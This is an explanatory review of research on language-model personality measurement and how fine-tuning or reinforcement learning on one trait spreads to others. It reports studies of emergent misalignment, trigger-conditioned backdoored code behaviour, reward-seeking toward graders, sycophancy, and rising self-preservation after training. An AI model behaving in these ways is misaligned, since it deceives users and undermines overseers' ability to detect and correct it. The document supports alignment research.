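In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the self-ratings of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behavior on tasks adapted from psychology. The sycophancy task, for example, tested whether a model that had judged a moral dilemma would change its answer to agree with a user when it saw the dilemma again with the user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction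 found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For one large model, Qwen3-235B, 82% of associations went in the human direction.

They also told models to take on an agreeable personality, which strongly raised self-rated agreeableness but had only weak and inconsistent effects on sycophancy. The self-ratings may be inaccurate, but agreeableness, as defined for people, may also be the wrong trait for predicting when a model gives in to a user.

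*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* matches the content of self-ratings and behavior more closely by turning questionnaire statements into scenarios. In this 2026 study, all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most chose the impulsive option in more than half of the scenarios. This contrast is hard to interpret because the middle of a rating scale needn't correspond to acting impulsively half the time. A more informative result is that self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait than others.

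*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the closest match to the human studies of agreement between raters. Contreras wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, instead of borrowing human traits. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers to the 240 rating-scale items formed five broad tendencies, and scores for these were almost the same from run to run (correlations of at least .965).

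Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the models to 20 ordinary user requests. Three other language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how the ratings correlated across the 25 models.

| Tendency | Self-ratings and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting and engaging) | .18 | .59 |
| Deference (staying in scope, withholding judgment) | −.10 | .25 |
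| Guardedness (caution and refusals) | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness (originality and strong opinions) | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers) | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

For comparison, Estonians' self-ratings correlated .56 with informants' ratings for domains and .31 for single items. The informants had often known the person for years, whereas Contreras's raters saw individual replies. But imprecise ratings can't explain the result for guardedness, which the raters judged most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while the human raters judged it slightly more guarded.

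Verbosity may be an exception, since its correlation of .40 rises to .71 after correction for unreliability. But with only 25 models, the uncorrected correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −.18 to .70, and self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12). In people, some of the items with the highest agreement also concern concrete habits, but one partial exception among five tendencies is too little to show that models follow the same pattern.

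These are broad scores, so they don't show whether any single item predicts a particular behavior. But Contreras found that two kinds of self-description, rating-scale items and multiple-choice scenarios, gave unrelated rankings of the models on the same tendency (an average correlation of −.07).

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, examined much narrower predictions. They tested 12 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured nine kinds of behavior in different situations, such as how often a model drops a correct answer under pressure in each of many school and university subjects, and then asked the models to predict these rates.

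Given only a description of the situation, a model predicted its own behavior with a correlation of .04. Giving it the exact test questions raised this to .24. When the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", the answers correlated .28 with the model's behavior, and the average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated .35. The predictions therefore partly reflect how AI systems tend to behave, but there is little sign that they capture what distinguishes one model from another. Asking a model about itself also made the answers more flattering, and frontier models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior.

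Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that, despite the low correlations, models can have narrow behavioral differences that their answers to questions don't reveal. The researchers estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation across situations was specific to each model by removing what the other models' behavior could predict. The model-specific share was only about 4% for which subjects a model found difficult, but about 97% for some policy breaches in tasks where models act as agents. These figures are upper limits and depend on which models are compared.

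### What the human tests would require

Researchers test nuances in people through retests, other people's ratings, stability over years and twin comparisons. Some of these tests have counterparts for models, but no study has yet applied all of those counterparts to one set of personality items. The match between the human tests and the model tests is therefore an analogy, and each part of it needs its own evidence.

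Repeating the same prompt is a weak test of reliability because models can be nearly deterministic. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and answered a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate runs. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the score was identical every time. Within a conversation, however, scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of five models.

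*Stable Personas* (2026) found that only about 7% of the variance came from differences between repeated conversations under the same conditions. That share was bound to be small, because the prompts for personas with low, moderate and high levels of ADHD symptoms had created large differences between conditions.

Paraphrasing an item is a stricter test than repeating it. *CAPE* (2025), a method for testing models' personality scores in context, rewords an item about worrying as "Stress over issues". Suppose the variance between models on an item is .40 common, .10 specific to the item's meaning, .30 specific to its exact wording and .20 random. Two answers to the same wording would correlate .80, but answers to two paraphrases only .50. Averaging 30 answers to each wording removes nearly all the random part, which raises the first correlation to .99 but the second only to .62. Many repeats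 can therefore make an item look extremely reliable even when much of the result depends on its phrasing.

The nearest existing measurement of item-specific variance in models uses words instead of personality items. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, five times each. They divided the variance in the ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its lasting reactions to particular words, and noise. The lasting reactions made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it seems.

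This is good evidence that models have reliable leanings that response bias can't explain. But it doesn't directly estimate nuances, because the analysis didn't remove broader patterns in those leanings. If one model rated all animal names as unusually masculine, the analysis would count that shared tendency as a reaction to each word. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the leanings persist in other contexts or predict behavior.

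Observed behavior would have to replace informants. To test an item about flattering users, researchers could measure flattery in many different conversations, then see whether the item predicts it better than the broad trait score does. They would need to be careful about using other language models as judges, because models and their AI judges may share a bias, as married couples can. In Contreras's study, self-rated responsiveness correlated .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings, though the difference was barely significant (p = .04). Researchers could check for this bias with human raters and simple counts, such as the number of disclaimers.

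The closest counterpart to stability over years is a comparison between versions of a model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable for about four months and across two versions, although prompts could shift them. A single model can't show rank-order stability, which requires comparing many models with their successors. Even then, a low correlation between versions wouldn't show that the original tendency was temporary, because a new version may come from a different starting model or from training meant to change the behavior in question.

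Heritability has no close counterpart in language models. Two models may share a starting model, training data or a developer, but researchers can't quantify how much they share the way they can for twins. Developers also choose these combinations deliberately. Similarity between related models could show that a tendency is passed on, but it wouldn't give anything like a heritability estimate.

Shared descent is also a problem for every other test, because related models aren't independent respondents. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the items that made up verbosity changed considerably. Yet closely related models can also differ widely. On Plisiecki and colleagues' main dimension, where scores ranged from −10.3 to 8.1, GPT-5.4-Pro scored lowest and GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. Researchers also disagree about whether one model is an individual. Sühr and colleagues suggest it might be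 a population from which each prompt draws a different respondent.

There are too few language models for the usual analysis of nuances. If researchers predicted an item from 30 facet scores in 56 models, even random numbers in place of the facet scores would seem to explain more than half of the item's variance (30 / 55). With 25 models, the regression would fit every answer perfectly and leave no residual. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .12, the typical agreement between raters on a NEO residual, would require about 540 independent models. Hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one model would not be independent, because they would share most of their training.

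## Can training change one behavior of a language model without moving its broad traits?

Training can sometimes change one behavior without moving a model's broad traits, but it usually changes other behaviors too. Researchers can study this directly by measuring a model and then a trained copy of it. They don't need hundreds of independent models, because the copies differ only in their training. However, most experiments so far compare one trait with another, rather than one behavior with the broad trait it belongs to.

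### How far other traits move

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised each of 24 traits in turn and measured the other 23. The traits ranged from agreeableness and neuroticism to sycophancy, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

Hunter and colleagues used four methods. Two of them add either an instruction or eight examples to the prompt and leave the model itself unchanged. The other two train the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, here 50 per trait. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A language model judged all the replies, and Hunter and colleagues standardized the scores so that a change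 of 1 equals one standard deviation of the scores on individual test questions.

In the median run, the other traits moved 0.27 times as far as the target. This ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and every kind of model. It is somewhat too high because it averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction, so random movement counts as spread to other traits.

Even a ratio of about a quarter could matter a great deal for a broad score. In the earlier example of a ten-item scale, a rise of one standard deviation in a single item raised the total by only 0.18. If the other nine items each rose by a quarter as much, the total would rise by 0.57, mostly because of those nine untrained items. If some of them fell instead, the total might hardly move.

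Some of the movement is unrelated to the target. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned copies on examples designed to express no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training moved traits about half as far as training on another trait typically did. Some traits also tended to move in the same direction whatever the target was, as in these examples from Qwen3.5-9B.

| Trait | Average change when other traits were the target | Change after neutral training |
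|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

In supervised fine-tuning, a trait's average shift in the other runs predicted its shift in a new run with a rank correlation of .58, even though the prediction used no information about the new run's target. In Qwen3.5-9B, these average shifts pointed strongly toward the base model (.88). One explanation is that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes the earlier training that turned the base model into an assistant.

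This makes some of the study's most worrying examples harder to interpret. Fine-tuning toward cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, averaged over the three models. But in Qwen3.5-9B, compliance rose by 0.56 on average when the target was something else, so much of the increase may not come from cooperation. The largest effect of this kind was a rise of 1.10 in self-preservation after training a model to claim that it was sentient. Those two traits at least seem related, since claiming to have experiences gives an obvious reason to object to being shut down.

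### Narrow flaws with broad effects

The best-known example of a narrow change spreading is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model almost never gave such answers.

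Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flawed code was identical with and without that request, so learning to write it can't have been enough to cause the spread. The examples differed in whether they implied that the assistant was deceiving a user or helping one.

The spread was also far from complete. Only a fifth of the answers to the selected questions were misaligned, and only about 6% on a larger set of questions. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers to about 5% of the selected questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later reported rates of up to 40% in smaller models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. How much a narrow flaw spreads therefore depends heavily on the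 training examples and the model.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, traces such shifts to directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each of three traits (evil, sycophancy and making things up), they computed a persona vector, the difference between the average activations when a prompt asked for the trait and when it asked for the opposite. They then fine-tuned two open models on a range of flawed datasets. Models whose activations had moved further along a trait's vector tended to show that trait more strongly, with correlations between .76 and .97.

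Adding a vector to the activations also brought out the trait, so the vectors can affect the behavior. But movement along one trait's vector also predicted the other traits, with correlations from .34 to .86. Training that moves activations along one vector is therefore likely to move them along the others, at least with datasets like these.

Good behavior can also spread beyond what was trained. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train several beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, including truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction), and found improvements on many other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in subject areas outside its training and on separate alignment tests. The results were much weaker in two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani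 and Jozdien suspect that their training data weren't good enough for these models, or that the models had less room to improve. Because the training targeted several traits at once, the results don't show how far the effects of training just one would spread.

### Keeping a change narrow

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to train a model to give bad medical advice without making it generally misaligned, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't reliably work. What did work was a penalty for changing the model's answers to anything else:

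total loss = error in imitating the bad medical advice + λ × difference from the original model on other subjects

Training minimizes the total loss, and a larger λ penalizes changes outside medicine more heavily. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere, so the narrow flaw was possible even though ordinary training had not produced it. When Turner and colleagues removed the penalty and kept training, the model became generally misaligned again. They also found that the general solution fitted the medical examples better for a given size of change to the model, which suggests that becoming generally bad was the easier way to learn to give bad medical advice.

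The penalty covers only the "other subjects" that researchers choose in advance, so it does not apply to a side effect that doesn't show up in any of those examples. The method also limits changes in all other behavior, which isn't necessary to keep broad traits stable, because a model could keep the same average agreeableness while many of its answers changed.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer et al., 2025) found that giving in to a user's false claim, flattering the user, and agreeing with a true claim corresponded to different directions in a language model's activations. Adding or removing one direction changed the corresponding behavior with little effect on the other two. This is close to what we would expect if sycophancy had nuances. But the study changed the activations while the model was running and didn't train it, and ordinary training on flattering replies might still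 change all three behaviors.

Training against a single test can also produce a change that is too narrow. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each failure had three to five tests with different sources and framings. The improvement didn't generalize when the agents optimized only one of these tests, but when they optimized all of them, the best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. A model's score on one test of deception can thus improve while its deception in general stays much the same.

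The main experiments by Chen and colleagues provide little evidence about side effects on other traits. The researchers worked on one failure at a time and screened each method only for losses in general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. A method that reduced sycophancy but made a model more deceptive would have passed. They also rejected a method only if its whole 95% confidence interval on these abilities lay below the original model's, so a method that caused a moderate loss could also pass.

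Chen and colleagues note that reducing one failure can worsen another. In a later experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore had the agent work on all ten failures together. They rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it notice more often that it was being tested. After more than 50 attempts, the best remaining method scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. It used only about 2,400 training examples.

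This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove several faults without adding new ones. But the agent tried many methods and kept one that passed, so its success doesn't show that side effects are rare. And because all ten failures were targets, the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could have changed one without affecting the other nine.

### Why rewards change traits that nobody rewarded

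Reinforcement learning can change a trait that has no place in the reward, as long as replies with the trait tend to score higher. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation. They give each reply a trait score s, for example 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over all the replies the model might give, weighted by their probability. A training step changes the probability of each reply by a factor ω, its new probability divided by its old one. If a given reply keeps the same trait score,

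change in T = covariance of ω and s

The covariance is positive when replies that show more of the trait become more likely on average. This covariance is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a characteristic becomes more or less common from one generation to the next.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions, each with a hint from the user. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, but the hints are usually right, so right answers tend to match them.

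| Answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, matches the hint | 35% | 1.2 | 42% |
| Right, doesn't match | 15% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Wrong, matches the hint | 15% | 0.8 | 12% |
| Wrong, doesn't match | 35% | 0.8 | 28% |

The share of answers that match the hint rises from 50% to 54%, although the reward is not based on the hint. The share would have stayed at 50% if matching answers had been equally common among right and wrong answers.

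A model could match more hints because it has become better at arithmetic, so Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy with wrong hints only. They compared how often a model picked a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it with how often it picked that answer when the hint suggested a different wrong one. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time, and without hints as a control. They ran each condition three times and tested the models on 512 questions. The changes in sycophancy calculated from the equation closely matched those they measured.

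That match is partly guaranteed, because the equation follows from the definitions. The experiment mainly tests whether a limited sample of answers is enough to estimate the equation's terms. Calculating ω also requires the model as it is after the training step, so the equation can break down a change that has already happened but can't forecast it. Nor does the equation explain why training on one kind of question changes answers to another kind, as in emergent misalignment, because ω already includes any such effect.

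A forecast has to start from the model before reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) proposes one for GRPO, a common method that compares several replies to the same prompt. In each batch, the push toward a behavior is

push = constant × share of replies with the behavior × their average advantage in reward

where the advantage is measured against the other replies in the group. With the same advantage, a behavior found in 20% of replies gets twenty times the push of one found in 1%. Using both quantities predicted how behaviors changed more accurately than using how common they were at the start. A behavior that never occurs gets no push at all, which agrees with a simulation by Soubki and colleagues in which a trait missing from all possible replies could neither rise nor fall.

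A narrow change is more likely when the behaviors developers aren't trying to change are rare or unrelated to the reward. Suppose developers want a model to praise good work more often. If the replies that score high for praise also tend to exaggerate, training will also increase exaggeration, unless the developers include enough examples in which honest praise scores better than exaggerated praise.

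Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research write that discussion of this question has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as figuring out what the grader rewards.

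If a model gets 1,000 training steps in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced in all 1,000. If those steps are split evenly across 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced in only 10, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* likewise finds, in a toy model, that enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

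The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At each stage, researchers taught the model that its grader liked one thing and another authority, such as its users, liked something else. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether variety in training explains the different results.

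In emergent misalignment, very uniform training had broad effects. This can be consistent with the prediction about variety if the broad tendency was already available to the model. A model trained on a lot of text about untrustworthy characters may need only a small adjustment to act like one, so it may not need varied training to reach that general solution. This is a guess, but it fits the finding that the general solution took a smaller change than the narrow one.

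### What human nuances can predict

Nuances in human personality show that a broad score doesn't determine its parts, and the same must be true of any score calculated by adding up a model's behaviors. But they don't show that a particular kind of training will change one part without changing the others. That depends on why the parts are correlated, and the reasons can be quite different in a model than in a person.

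*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately linked two behaviors in a language model. Researchers fine-tuned the model on documents about a fictional character, Ducky, who explains science like a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The documents alone changed neither behavior much. The researchers then trained the model on replies that explained science like a rubber duck but didn't mention friendship, and it also began to discourage human friendships. The same training didn't have this effect without the earlier documents.

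Nobody would expect these two behaviors to correlate in people. They went together in the model only because its earlier training text described a character with both. So the same training can have a narrow effect on one model and a broader effect on another, depending on the text each was trained on before. This fits what Marks, Lindsey and Olah call the persona selection model, in which a language model learns many characters from text and later training selects among them. A model trained to flatter might then take on other habits of characters who flatter.

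If models learn about personality from human writing, their traits might still change together roughly as human traits correlate. Li and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *BIG5-CHAT*. They fine-tuned Llama models toward high or low levels of single Big Five traits, and the correlations among the resulting trait scores were closer to those in people than the correlations from prompting were. However, these scores came from questionnaires, which often don't match how a model behaves.

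Hunter and colleagues tested the idea on behavior. They matched each of their 24 traits to its nearest human counterpart and had Claude Opus 5.5 supply the known correlations between those counterparts. These correlations predicted the effects of supervised fine-tuning with a rank correlation of .32, or .41 for pairs with the strongest human correlations. Different models' results correlated .69 with one another, so Hunter and colleagues consider the human pattern to account for about half of what is predictable. As a share of variance, it is closer to a fifth (.32² / .69²). Errors in the correlations Claude supplied could have lowered the figure somewhat.

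Some results went the opposite way from the human pattern. For example, fine-tuning toward cooperation made models less agreeable and less caring toward users. Across all the trained and prompted versions, sycophancy varied mainly with narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence. Agreeableness belonged to a separate group, although people might expect it to go with flattery. The HEXACO model of human personality also links flattery with self-importance, through low honesty-humility, but in the language models honesty-humility formed a third group with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

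The three groups accounted for about half of the variance in 19 traits. The other half is a mixture of error and variation specific to one trait, much like the residual of a questionnaire item, and one run for each combination of trait, method and model is not enough to separate them. Self-preservation was hardly related to any of the groups, yet harmless training raised it more often than any other concerning trait. Both findings can be true because Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average effect before they looked for groups, which removes an increase that occurs in nearly every run.

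Even with better data, human correlations also couldn't predict whether training one trait changes a second trait more than training the second changes the first, because a correlation is the same in both directions. Fine-tuning toward spitefulness changed how models reasoned far more than training that way of reasoning changed their spitefulness. Across all pairs, the effect of training one trait on another predicted the reverse effect poorly in supervised fine-tuning (.18) and better in reinforcement learning (.56).

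The side effects also depended on the training method. For supervised fine-tuning, results from the other models predicted a model's side effects with a correlation of .71, while results from reinforcement learning on the same model predicted them with a correlation of only .42. Part of the agreement between models must come from their shared training examples, and two of the three models are closely related. Still, asking whether two behaviors are connected in a model makes little sense without specifying the kind of training.

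Asking a language model to predict the side effects of training helps only a little. Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions correlated about .35 with the results, and the models' predictions about themselves correlated .24. Testing another model that has had the same training is much more informative, and it can take little compute if that model is small.

### What an unchanged broad score can hide

As in people, changes in different parts of a broad score can cancel out. If a model learns to flatter people about their work but also to contradict their factual errors, its sycophancy score might stay the same, even though users would immediately notice the difference.

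Scores near the end of a scale can also hide changes. If a judge already scores most of a model's replies close to 0 for spitefulness, training that makes the model less spiteful can't visibly lower the scores. Hunter and colleagues left out some comparisons for this reason when they checked whether effects were the same in both directions.

The change may also appear only in certain situations. In one version of the insecure code experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger. After training, the model behaved badly only when the trigger was present. A test without the trigger would not have detected the change, no matter how many questions it included.

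The Ducky experiment shows that a model's response to later training can change before its behavior does. After training on the documents, both of the character's behaviors were almost at their original levels, so a comparison at that stage would have found nothing wrong. The difference appeared after the next round of training, which was on something harmless. Developers usually train a model in several stages, so they may miss such a change if they check the model only right after the stage that worries them.

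### Comparing a model before and after training

To find out whether one behavior can change alone, researchers would need to measure it separately from the rest of its broad trait. If the trained behavior were flattery about users' work, they could test that flattery, other forms of sycophancy such as giving in to users on facts, and more distant behaviors such as honesty about the model's own mistakes. The broad score should leave out the trained behavior, just as studies of nuances leave an item out of its own facet score.

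The tests should use conversations that differ from the training examples in topic and wording. They should also measure behavior, because models' self-descriptions predict it poorly. In the reinforcement learning runs by Hunter and colleagues, the same language model supplied the reward and scored the results. A trained model could therefore have learned to write replies that this judge scores highly, which might have raised its scores on several traits. A second AI judge agreed closely with the first on a sample of 1,200 replies (.92), but the researchers only spot-checked the scores against human judgment.

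Traits move even when the training data contain nothing about them, so a neutral comparison is essential. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how likely models were to name various animals while they trained on data with no preference for any animal. Some probabilities rose and others fell, all irregularly, and a few spiked and then returned. Animals that were more likely at the start fluctuated more, with correlations of .83 and .87 in two kinds of data, probably in part because a probability near zero has little room to move. Since the amount of fluctuation differs, each behavior needs its own neutral baseline, preferably at several points in training.

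The neutral examples should also come from the same source as the flattering ones. When Hunter and colleagues trained an older model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on text from other models, its traits tended to shift toward those of the model that wrote the text. The correlation was .90 for one source model, .71 for another, and .38 for a third, which was no better than chance. If one model writes the flattering replies and another writes the neutral ones, the comparison will mix the effect of flattery with differences between the two models.

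Researchers would also have to repeat the training. Thousands of answers from one trained copy measure that copy precisely, but they don't show whether another run would give the same result. Suppose that identical runs differ by a standard deviation of 0.2 in a broad score. With three flattery runs and three neutral runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.45 in each direction, so an observed difference of zero would not rule out a sizable change. With ten runs of each kind, the interval extends about 0.19 in each direction.

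To claim that the broad trait didn't move, researchers should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the change lies inside that limit. Failing to find a significant change is weak evidence, because a study with little data can easily miss a real one.

Average side effects, like broad scores, can hide what changed. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) changed models' activations to move one Big Five trait at a time, and summarized the results as the average movement of the other four traits per unit of movement in the target. A value of .25 could mean that all four moved a quarter as far as the target, or that one moved as far as the target and the other three stayed still. The first would suggest a weak effect across the whole personality, and the second a strong connection between two traits. Results for each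 behavior would show which had happened, and whether the same behaviors moved when researchers repeated the training with a different method.
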